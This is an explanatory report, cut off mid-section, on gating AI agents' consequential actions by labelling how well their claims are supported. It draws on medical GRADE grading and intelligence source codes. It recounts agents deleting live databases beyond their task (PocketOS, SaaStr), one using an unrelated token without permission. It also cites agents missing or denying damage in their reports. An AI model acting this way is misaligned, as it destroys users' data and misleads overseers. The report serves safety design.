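# Epistemic status labels on AI agents' claims as a condition for action

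## What a claim label is and how it could control an action

An epistemic status label is a short mark on a statement that records what supports it, namely whether somebody saw the thing, heard about it, worked it out or only supposed it. One proposal for making AI agents safer is to label the claims in an agent's reasoning this way and have a program block a risky action when the claims behind the action have too little support.

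The phrase "epistemic status" comes from blogging, where writers around the online forum LessWrong often open an essay with a line such as "Epistemic status: speculative" to tell readers how much weight to give it. Some languages build this information into their grammar. A Turkish speaker who saw Ali arrive says *Ali geldi*, while one who only heard about it, or inferred it from his shoes in the hall, says *Ali gelmiş*. Tuyuca, a language of the northwest Amazon, has five sets of verb endings for this purpose. English doesn't require such marking, so an AI agent writing in English can state a guess in the same form as something it observed.

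### Agents, tool calls and gates

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) defines an agent as software in which a language model chooses which tools to use and bases its next steps on the results. A tool call is a request that the model generates in a fixed format, for example to run a shell command, open a web page or send a payment. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the task is finished.

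Many tool calls only gather information. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) borrows a distinction from the cognitive scientists Kirsh and Maglio, between epistemic actions, which uncover information or make it easier to use, and pragmatic actions, which advance the task itself. Consequential actions matter most for safety. These are tool calls that change something outside the agent, such as deleting data, making a payment or sending a message.

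An agent's claims connect what it reads to what it changes. A claim is a statement in the agent's reasoning or report that a later step relies on. Suppose an agent told to free some disk space lists a directory, writes "these are old build files", and generates a command to delete them. The command is justified only if that sentence is true, but nothing in the command shows where the sentence came from. The sentence also stays in the running text, where the model rereads it at every later step alongside actual tool results.

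Software can make the confusion worse. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes an agent that calls an "expert" tool, which is itself a language model. The tool returns a diagnosis of pneumonia as a hypothesis with a confidence of 0.65, but the surrounding system records it as an observation. The system then allows the agent to assert the diagnosis outright, although there is no new evidence about the patient.

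A gate is a rule or program that allows, blocks or defers an action before it runs. The "are you sure?" box on a computer is a primitive one. A gate that used labels would look up the claims an action depends on and check their labels.

Five labels cover most claims in an agent's reasoning. A claim is *observed* when a tool result or a document the agent read directly shows it, and that evidence is about the same thing as the claim. It is *reported* when a person, a document or another agent asserts it and nobody has checked it. It is *inferred* when the agent derived it from other claims. It is *correlational* when the only support is that two things occurred together, with no evidence that changing one changes the other. It is *assumed* when the agent took it as true without support. Each definition needs an exact test before software can apply it.

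### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held live customer data, and the backups, as Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where developers try out changes before release, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of cloud storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. In an unrelated file it found an API token, a string of characters that a program uses to prove it is authorized to act. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database, without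 requiring confirmation.

The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of these customers, the founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Crane announced the following Monday that the lost data had been recovered.

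Crane, who had created the token to add and remove web domains, says that Railway did not warn that it could also delete volumes and offered no way to restrict it. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

Crane questioned the agent afterwards, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* prints the reply. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". It said it had not verified this, checked whether other environments shared the volume's ID, or read Railway's documentation on the point. The agent had therefore acted on a false claim, that deleting this volume would affect only staging (the "scope claim").

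That account deserves less trust than it got in the headlines. A language model asked to explain a disaster will generate an explanation, whether or not it matches what happened inside the model at the time. Live Science points out that agents can also produce text that appeases the user. Agents can also fail to report damage they did. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested small models on database tasks with hidden hazards. When agents did damage and then reported on their work, they missed or denied the change in at least 4% of the reports.

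The command itself, which both Crane and Abdelwahab published, is better evidence. It contains a volume ID and an instruction to delete, and nothing that would limit the deletion to staging. None of these accounts mentions a check. A full session log would show whether there was one. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which reconstructs AI-related losses for insurers, would give the incident a higher evidence score if PocketOS had kept matching records of prompts, plans and tool calls.

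### The same episode with labels

The deletion relied on the claims below, each shown with the label it should have had just before the command ran. The list is a reconstruction from the published accounts, and the agent may never have written some of these claims down.

| Claim | Support at the time | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The staging credentials do not match | The agent met the mismatch during the task | Observed |
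| Deleting the volume will clear the mismatch | At best, reasoning from the mismatch | Inferred |
| Deleting the volume affects staging only | A guess, by the agent's own account | Assumed |
| This token is meant for such a deletion | None; it lay in an unrelated file | Assumed |
| The user wants the volume deleted | None; nobody had asked for it | Assumed |
| A mistaken deletion can be undone | None; true of Railway's dashboard, false of this call | Assumed |

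The mismatch is the only claim in the table with direct support, and also the only one that is irrelevant to whether the deletion is safe.

A gate needs a list of which of these claims matter, and *From Evidence to Action* (2026) supplies a way to write one. Its test set, SafeActBench, gives each consequential action *a* a set of requirements R(*a*), the facts that an agent must establish before it acts. A fact counts as established only if, at the time of execution, the task context or earlier observations provide valid evidence for it about the relevant entity. The benchmark uses these requirements to score agents and hides them from the agents, but a gate could enforce the same kind of list by allowing *a* only if every claim in R(*a*) has a label good enough for that claim.

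For deleting a volume, R(*a*) might hold two claims: that no other environment uses the volume, and that the user asked for the deletion. Suppose the gate requires the first claim to be labeled "observed" and the second to be backed by a request from the user in the conversation. When the agent generates a delete command, the gate finds that the first claim is labeled "assumed" and that the user made no such request, so it blocks the command before anything reaches Railway. The agent can still make read-only calls, so it can look up what the volume is attached to. If the lookup showed that the volume was attached to the live database, the first claim would be false.

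Even in this favorable example, a gate that went by tool names would have detected only "run a shell command". The agent used a general-purpose shell command to send a web request, and the word `volumeDelete` was in the body of that request. Every kind of gate has this problem, with or without labels.

The other problem is that an agent cannot label a claim it never formed. Wang and colleagues collected 72 incidents in which agents caused real-world harm. In 62 of them, there was no attacker, and the agent did what its task asked but missed an ordinary hazard. In one such incident, in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted SaaStr's live database during a code freeze. The researchers rebuilt the incident offline as a repository whose tests shared the production database, and made a control copy whose tests used a temporary one. Current models wiped the production rows in about half of the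 sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across all the rebuilt incidents, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the hazard blamed for the incident was absent.

An agent may run a test suite without ever writing "the test database is separate from the live one". A gate that checked only the claims the agent wrote would miss this assumption, so the list of required claims has to come from outside the agent, and the gate has to treat a missing claim as an assumed one.

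### Where the gate gets its information

Engineers could build the gate in three quite different ways, and PocketOS would have gone differently under each.

A system could gate actions on self-labels, which the agent writes on its own claims. This is easy to set up because it needs only an instruction. *Label Speculation as Inferred or Unknown*, a working rule for code review with a version addressed to agents, calls for marking claims as observed, inferred, assumed or unknown wherever the level of evidence matters. This is sensible because a reviewer who writes "this cannot happen" may only mean that a search turned up no caller.

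At PocketOS, the gate would have blocked the action if the agent had labelled its claim about scope "assumed", and allowed it if the label had been "observed". The agent did call the claim a guess afterwards, but by then the user was angry and the admission could no longer block the action. Its reply also quoted, in capitals, a rule against guessing that it had broken, so it could presumably break a rule about labels too.

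Or they could gate actions on record-based labels, which software computes from the log of what the agent read and did. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) sorts an agent's claims with terms from classical Indian theories of knowledge. A blood pressure of 120/80 is *pratyakṣa* (perception), and "this suggests low cardiovascular risk" is *anumāna* (inference). The scheme shows the user both claims with different trust indicators and leaves the decision to the user. A gate would instead allow or block an action based on the label.

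*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gives an exact version of the underlying test. Let σ be the set of all states of the world that could have produced what the agent observed, and φ the set of states in which the claim is true. The evidence shows that the claim is true if σ lies wholly inside φ, and false if the two sets do not overlap. Otherwise the claim is open. If the PocketOS agent had seen the volume's ID in a staging file, for example, the scope claim would have stayed open, because the file would be compatible both with only staging using the volume and with the live site using it too.

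The paper's example is an agent that has to cancel a reservation and finds two under the same name. The agent may go ahead once it has seen that only one fits, once the user has said which, or once it has disclosed its doubt while the cancellation can still be undone. The PocketOS agent met none of these conditions, and it could not have met the last, because deletions through Railway's API took effect immediately. The weak point of this approach is the log. If a tool's output is really another model's guess, as in the pneumonia case, software that labels every tool result "observed" will let the agent act on that guess.

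The remaining option is to ignore claims and judge only the action. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a rule on permanent deletion that covers removing any file, "even when a comment calls it safe or generated". Claude Code's auto mode takes roughly this approach. A gate with such a rule would have stopped the PocketOS command regardless of what the agent believed about staging, provided the gate recognised the web request as a deletion.

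Crane came to much the same view, writing that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement belongs in the token system and in the code that handles destructive requests. Railway's fix is consistent with this view, since deletions through the API now wait 48 hours before they become final, regardless of who requests them or why. Kaya and colleagues compare PocketOS with the SaaStr case and a third deletion, at DataTalks.Club. They observe that in all three cases the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and a layer the agent could not reach saved the data.

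The drawback is that this kind of gate is blunt. The deletion rule's targets include `node_modules` and `dist`, folders that programmers routinely delete and regenerate. A gate that stops every such command will annoy people until they switch it off, and distinguishing a disposable folder from a live database requires a claim about what is being deleted.

### Accuracy and permission

Whether the labels are accurate is a separate question from whether permission to act should depend on them. It is easy to mistake an answer to either one for an answer to both.

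Someone can check the accuracy of an agent's labels by comparing them with the log and counting the cases of mislabelling, where a claim carries a stronger label than its support warrants. Even if every label were accurate, people would still need a policy for which actions to permit.

An agent might correctly mark "this is the live database" as observed and delete the database anyway. Results from Wang and colleagues support this concern. When they added a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they added a note that gave only the fact, most of the harm remained, even though the fact was as well supported as anything else the agents had read.

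However, weak support is sometimes enough when an action is easy to reverse. A bank that freezes a card because the spending pattern looks like theft is acting on a correlational claim, but the freeze is easy to lift, and few customers would want the bank to wait for an observation of theft. If Railway's 48-hour delay had covered its API in April, the same unchecked guess about staging would have interrupted PocketOS only until someone undid the action.

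Some permission also cannot come from a label on a factual claim. Suppose the agent had checked and found that the volume did belong only to staging. The scope claim would have been observed and true, but nobody had asked the agent to delete the volume.

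## How medicine grades evidence and ties it to recommendations

Medicine already has a working system of claim labels. The expert panels that write treatment guidelines rate how certain they can be about a treatment's effects, and the rating limits how firmly they should recommend it. They usually use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which *Assessing causality in epidemiology* describes as the most widely adopted approach of its kind. GRADE's rules had accumulated across many articles, so in 2025 the medical journal BMJ published the essentials in seven parts as Core GRADE, which Guyatt introduces in *Core GRADE 1* (2025).

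### Rating a body of evidence

GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. A "high" rating means the raters are very confident that the true effect of a treatment lies close to the estimate from the studies. A "moderate" rating means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. Raters assess all the studies on a question together and give a separate rating for each outcome, because researchers who can count deaths reliably may still lose touch with many patients before asking about their quality of life.

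Raters have to specify the exact claim before rating its certainty, because the same trials can warrant different ratings for different claims. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a review of trials that gave corticosteroids to patients with pneumonia. The drugs led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (the range in which the true effect plausibly lies) from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the claim is that the drugs prevent some deaths, the whole interval supports it, so raters don't lower the certainty. If the claim is that they prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, part of the interval falls short, so raters lower it. If the threshold is 5 deaths per 1,000, the whole interval meets it and the certainty again stays the same.

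The starting level depends on the type of study. Randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happened to get the treatment with people who did not, start at low. These two groups may differ in ways that affect the outcome, and Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Core GRADE 4* that such differences can persist even after statistical adjustment.

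Raters then look for five kinds of problem:

- Risk of bias: the researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the results, for example by letting patients know which treatment they were getting.
- Imprecision: the confidence interval is too wide to settle the claim.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree with each other.
- Indirectness: the studies covered different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in the claim.
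- Publication bias: studies with disappointing results never appeared in print.

A serious problem lowers the certainty rating by one level, and a very serious one lowers it by two. These deductions add up, but the rating cannot fall below very low, according to Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021).

Publication bias can be large. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues cite a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive. A doctor who read every published trial would therefore have found 48 that seemed positive and only three that did not.

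Raters can also raise certainty, mainly for observational studies. GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook* lists three reasons: a large effect, a dose-response gradient (more of the treatment goes with more of the effect), and confounding that would have hidden the effect rather than created it. Core GRADE keeps only the first two. Raters consider going up one level if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold. The odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for babies who slept on their backs, which is enough for one level.

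Dose-response gradients are easier to get wrong. Several studies found that the more coffee people drank, the more likely they were to get pancreatic cancer. Smoking turned out to explain the pattern, since smokers drank more coffee and heavy smokers drank the most. *GRADE guidance 38* (2023) therefore tells reviewers to check that a gradient is credible before raising the rating for it, and to raise it by one level at most.

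### A rating from start to finish

Mitral stenosis is a narrowing of one of the heart's valves. Doctors can widen the valve by open surgery or through a tube threaded into the heart. A patient will want to know which method leaves people with fewer symptoms of heart failure years later. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes a review that found six randomized trials of the two methods, with a total of 458 patients.

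| Step | What the reviewers had | Certainty after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Six randomized trials | High |
| Indirectness | Valve area at 30 months; no trial measured long-term symptoms | Moderate |
| Imprecision | A difference of 0.13 cm², with an interval from 0.09 lower to 0.35 higher | Low |
| Inconsistency | Results that varied between trials | Very low |

The reviewers concluded, with very low certainty, that the two methods probably differ little, if at all, in their effect on symptoms. That rating placed the evidence from six randomized trials one level below where evidence from an observational study starts.

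Valve area is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for something patients care about. Patients with larger valve areas generally have fewer symptoms, so the substitution is reasonable. But Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues treat surrogates as the most worrying kind of indirectness, because treatments that improve a surrogate often improve the real outcome less than hoped.

### The CAST trial

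The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known case of this, and its result was much worse than disappointing. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that these beats are a risk factor for death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. The reasoning was that since the extra beats were associated with death, drugs that stopped them should prevent deaths.

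The investigators first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. It did in about three quarters of them, and only these patients were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo in the main comparison. The treatment had therefore already worked, by the surrogate measure, in everyone compared.

In 1989 the investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo. The investigators tested a third drug, moricizine, in a follow-up trial and stopped that trial early too, partly because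 of excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks.

The extra beats did predict death, but nobody had shown that removing them with a drug would save anyone. Changing something that predicts an outcome does not necessarily change the outcome. In this report's terms, the claim behind the treatment was correlational, but doctors acted on it as though it were causal.

A panel using today's rules would probably have caught this. Core GRADE suggests lowering certainty by two levels when a surrogate is very indirect, so even excellent trials of how well the drugs suppressed extra beats would have given only low certainty that the drugs prevented deaths. In the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) report, the investigators still called the mechanism behind the excess deaths unknown, but a randomized comparison of deaths was enough to change the advice.

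### From certainty to a recommendation

A GRADE panel rates its recommendation separately from its evidence. The recommendation is either strong or weak (also called "conditional"). *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) defines its strength as the panel's confidence that a treatment's good effects outweigh its bad ones. This strength depends on more than the evidence. For example, after a kidney transplant, the drug tacrolimus preserves the new kidney better than cyclosporine does but gives more patients diabetes. Even a panel that was certain of both effects might make only a weak recommendation, because patients can reasonably choose either drug.

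Panels make such judgments visible with a checklist called the Evidence to Decision framework, which covers the size of the benefits and harms, how much people value each outcome, and the certainty of the evidence. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* adds that a panel may also consider cost, equity, acceptability and feasibility. Some panels put numbers on the values, such as an American panel on blood-clot prevention, which assumed that a typical patient would value avoiding one stroke as much as avoiding three serious bleeds in the gut. A doctor whose patient feels differently can then see that the advice may not suit that patient.

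GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation, but links the two. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) says that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. When certainty is low, the recommendation should be conditional except in special circumstances. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* lists five such circumstances. In each, a panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved the recommendation wrong.

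| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| The illness threatens life, and the treatment might help without prohibitive harm | The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended oseltamivir for avian flu, using evidence from seasonal flu |
| The benefit is uncertain but the harm is well established | An international guideline advised against azathioprine with prednisone for a lung-scarring disease |
| Two options seem equally good, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | UpToDate, a clinical reference, recommended clearing a bacterial infection rather than radiotherapy for an early lymphoma |
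| Two options are equally good on solid evidence, and one may be more harmful | A guideline advised against certain newer anticoagulants in pregnancy |
| The treatment might do catastrophic harm | The Endocrine Society advised against testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

In four of the five cases, the panel steers people away from the riskier option. The avian flu case is the only one where weak evidence justifies strong advice to do more, and the alternative there was to leave a deadly disease untreated.

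Panels have often broken the rule. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (Alexander and colleagues, 2014) counted how often WHO did so. According to a summary by i-Base, an HIV information group, the 43 WHO guidelines that used GRADE contained 456 recommendations, of which 289 were strong. The panels had rated the evidence as low certainty for 95 of the strong recommendations and very low for another 65, or about 55% of the strong recommendations in total. A follow-up, *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, compared such recommendations with the five special situations and found that they often did not fit GRADE's guidance.

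The panels accurately rated the evidence as weak, published the rating, and made the strong recommendation anyway. Alexander and colleagues mention that experts are sometimes reluctant to give weak advice. Whatever the reason, accurate labels did not restrain people who were free to ignore them. A gate on an AI agent could block the action, but someone would have to write the exceptions in advance. Without them, the gate would also block the equivalent of oseltamivir for avian flu.

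### How well raters agree

Two people can follow the same rules and still give different ratings. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) tested this with members of the GRADE Working Group and students of research methods in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*. After two training exercises, each rater assessed the evidence for 16 outcomes alone, first by impression and then using GRADE, before agreeing on a joint rating with a randomly chosen partner. Agreement between two people using GRADE independently was moderate among both Working Group members and students.

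In *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues applied GRADE to two large reviews, of 48 and 125 studies. Experienced reviewers reached only poor to moderate agreement as measured by kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

Some of the disagreement comes from cutoffs that nobody can justify from data. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues describe one review that rated a trial at high risk of bias if it failed a single checklist item, another that required two failures out of seven, and a third that required three out of eight. They doubt that research will ever settle which cutoff is right, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias. They advise choosing a cutoff, stating it and giving the reason.

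Researchers have also had language models do part of the grading, usually the judgment about risk of bias. The results from 2025 are mixed:

- *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* used RoB 2, a standard checklist. The models' overall verdicts matched those in published Cochrane reviews 57.5% of the time when the question was the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and 70% when it was the effect of sticking to it.
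- In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, the model agreed with human reviewers more often than some human reviewers agree with each other. It fell clearly short of the best human agreement, which is about 80%.
- Claude 2, an older model, reached only slight to fair agreement with Cochrane's reviewers in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*.

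These percentages are a poor guide to how well a current model could apply the whole GRADE method, because risk of bias is only one input to a GRADE rating and newer models have replaced all of those tested. The kinds of question the models had difficulty with are more informative. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* compared ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 with human raters on four checklists and found very high agreement on two with well-defined criteria. In 2026, *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* had ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score research abstracts. The models agreed moderately with human experts on overall quality and content criteria, and much less on subjective criteria.

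The same study found that the three models agreed better with each other than with the experts. This weakens the case for polling several models the way medicine uses several raters, because a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it seems if the models share their mistakes.

### What carries over to agents

Indirectness is probably the most useful part of GRADE for agents, because an agent often has good evidence about something close to what it needs to know. At PocketOS, a staging file containing the volume's ID would have been only indirect evidence for the scope claim. A label that recorded only "read from a file" would not show this, just as "six randomized trials" does not show the problem with the heart valve studies.

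Evidence can also become indirect with time. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from Covid, and WHO recommended them. Then the omicron variant spread, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralized it much less well. Nobody had found a flaw in the trials, but Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues report that WHO's panel decided they were now only very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs. An agent that checked a database's status an hour ago has the same problem if another program may have changed it since.

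Medicine's uneven treatment of weak evidence is also worth copying. Weak evidence that a storage volume holds live data is enough reason to leave it alone, but equally weak evidence that it is disposable doesn't justify deleting it. The same label should count for more as a reason to hold back than as a reason to act. How much support each kind of action needs is a separate problem.

GRADE's starting levels are a poor fit for most of an agent's claims. They address the difficulty of telling what a treatment does on average, but an agent more often needs a single fact about the system in front of it. One lookup can settle which environments use a volume, and a randomized trial would not improve on that. GRADE makes a similar exception. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found perforations in 0.85 per 1,000, and Core GRADE counts this as high-certainty evidence even without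 a control group, because perforations hardly ever happen to people who have not had the procedure. The starting levels are relevant when an agent makes a claim about causes, such as "restarting the server fixed the error".

The biggest difference between medical grading and agents' labels is who does the rating and how fast. Guideline panels grade whole bodies of evidence slowly, with several raters who can argue about the result. Even scoring 160 abstracts took the human reviewers in the 2026 study more than two weeks, while the agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds. An agent that labels its own claims is also like a researcher grading their own trial, with no second rater to object.

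Agents have one advantage over guideline panels: they can often resolve uncertainty with one more read-only call. A panel that is unsure whether a drug saves lives may have to wait years for a trial, and has to advise doctors in the meantime.

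## How intelligence analysts grade sources and judgments

Intelligence analysts often have to assess a single report from one person without being able to check it against experimental evidence. They have labeled such reports since the Second World War, when British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code, also known as the NATO system. The code grades each report's source with a letter and its content with a number. Analysts in US agencies follow separate rules for wording judgments that combine many reports.

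### The Admiralty code

The table gives the wording that Samet tested on US Army officers in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975). NATO has since changed a few of the words.

| Letter | Source | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
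| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on how often the source's earlier reports turned out to be true. A source with no record gets an F, however convincing it seems. The number depends on how well the content fits everything else the analyst knows. F and 6 mean only that the rater has no basis for a judgment, so they are not the worst grades.

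Army doctrine told raters to choose the letter and the number independently, because the accuracy of a report doesn't always match the reliability of its source. If a trusted informant reports that a brigade left its barracks overnight, but satellite pictures show it still there, the right code is A5. That code would lead readers to ask where the informant got the story. A rater who compromised on C3 would hide the conflict between the informant's reliability and the satellite evidence.

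Rating the source and the content independently also keeps readers from counting the source's reliability twice. If a rater gives the content a 2 only because the source is a B, a reader will think the content has some support beyond the source's reliability.

### How officers used the code

In practice, the two ratings usually match. Samet describes an Army field exercise in which Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) collected the ratings on incoming reports. Codes with matching ranks (A1, B2, C3 and so on) made up 87% of the ratings, and B2 alone made up 74%, so the codes were not much help in choosing between reports.

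Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, suggest that B2 is so popular because it presents the information as valuable without making the rater look overconfident or uncritical. Raters also make mistakes. When Baker and Mace later compared the ratings of officers on an intelligence course with the answers their school considered correct, about 15% of the letters and 49% of the numbers differed, and a flow chart of simple questions did not help.

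Matching codes can come from careful rating. Reliable sources should produce true reports more often, so even a rater who judged every report perfectly would write B2 more often than B5. To test how officers understood this, Samet gave 37 Army captains one half of a code and asked how likely each value of the other half was. Ten of them answered as if the letter carried no information about the number, giving each number a one-in-six chance. This follows the doctrine literally, but it implies that a source's record has no bearing on whether its next report is true. The other 27 expected the ranks to match. When Samet asked whether they could make the two judgments independently, 24 of the 37 said no.

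Samet also tested how the captains used the codes. They read 100 pairs of reports, each pair predicting attacks on two different camps, and judged which attack was more likely. In each pair, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number. The captains chose the attack with the better number in 72% of the pairs, and in 78% when they repeated the task two weeks later. They gave an attack reported as C1 an average probability of 87%, compared with 74% for A3.

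The captains mostly agreed on how to rank the codes, with an average correlation of 0.89 between any two captains' rankings, but they disagreed on what probabilities the words stood for. "Fairly reliable" and "possibly true" each meant anything from a 40% to an 80% chance that a report was true, depending on the captain.

More recent experiments suggest that the wording of the question also affects how people use the codes. When 74 Canadian and British analysts judged the accuracy of information from its code alone, they usually gave the letter and the number about equal weight. When asked how trustworthy the same information was, they gave more weight to the letter, although the question was not about the source. A group of 175 members of the public answered similarly, so training in intelligence work probably doesn't explain the pattern.

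Mandel, Irwin and colleagues reported in 2023 that analysts gave less repeatable answers when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5. That finding now looks doubtful because it mostly disappeared in larger experiments and when the original data were scored with a different formula.

The number scale is also flawed because grades 2 to 5 describe how likely the content is, while grade 1 describes whether other sources confirm it. Samet asks what a rater should do when a few sources confirm each other on something highly improbable. Their agreement is even weaker evidence if they all heard it from the same person.

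Samet proposed replacing the code with a single number for the chance that a report is true, and 21 of the 37 captains also preferred a single scale. A single number is easier to act on, but it would not show which check a report needs. A report rated 50% because its source is unknown needs a different check from one rated 50% because good sources disagree.

### Separating information from judgment

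Analysts also have to label their own conclusions. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) describes an officer briefing colleagues on aerial photographs. The officer said that there was a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway and that it was "almost certainly" a military airfield. The photographs showed the airfield, but its military purpose was the officer's judgment. An agent using epistemic status labels would mark the airfield's existence as "observed" and its purpose as "inferred".

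The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Directive 203, requires analysts at all of them to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap, analysts should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

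To do that, the PocketOS agent would have had to write two sentences before the deletion: "I am assuming that only staging uses this volume. If that is wrong, this command will destroy live data." The agent would have needed no new evidence to write the second sentence, which gives a reason to look up the volume first.

ODNI also tells analysts to keep likelihood separate from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, while confidence depends on how good the basis for that estimate is. Someone tossing a fair coin can put heads at 50% with high confidence. If asked which of two unknown chess players will win, the same person might also say 50%, but with low confidence, because seeing the players' records could completely change the estimate. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

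Likelihood and confidence are not fully independent, however. An analyst who puts an event at 99% has left almost no room for the estimate to rise, and would contradict themselves by adding that they had low confidence in it. Irwin and Mandel found in 2023 that analysts and laypeople both treat the two as related.

For likelihood, Directive 203 allows two sets of terms and gives each term a range:

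| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Some of these ranges are too wide to use as a condition for action. If an agent were allowed to delete a volume whenever it was "likely" to be disposable, the chance of destroying something that mattered could be as high as 45%.

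Amendments in 2022 and 2023 reorganized the office that handles complaints about analysis and made yearly training compulsory, but did not change these ranges. The Federation of American Scientists' list of published directives, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no revision from 2025 or 2026, but it also omits the 2022 and 2023 amendments, so it could be missing a newer one.

### How readers understand the words

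Official ranges exist because readers disagree about what such words mean. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, meant about a 65 percent chance. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what probability they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Dhami (2018) describes research showing that people use the same phrase for different degrees of uncertainty and different phrases for the same degree. A phrase can also suggest a different probability depending on whether it describes a military operation's chance of success or its chance of failure.

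Publishing a table of ranges does little to fix this if readers don't have it in front of them. In *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*, Wintle and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements that used Directive 203's terms. Without guidance, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. When the range followed the term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", they matched 66% of the time. Linking to the table, or showing it in a box when the reader pointed at the term, did not help much.

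Even with the numbers in the sentence, about a third of the interpretations were wrong. The official ranges may be part of the problem. In other experiments, readers understood lists of terms better when researchers had based the ranges on how people already use the words.

### Curveball

In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. His main witness, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, said he had supervised one, but he had made the story up. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2004) and a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb (2005) investigated how the story ended up in Powell's speech.

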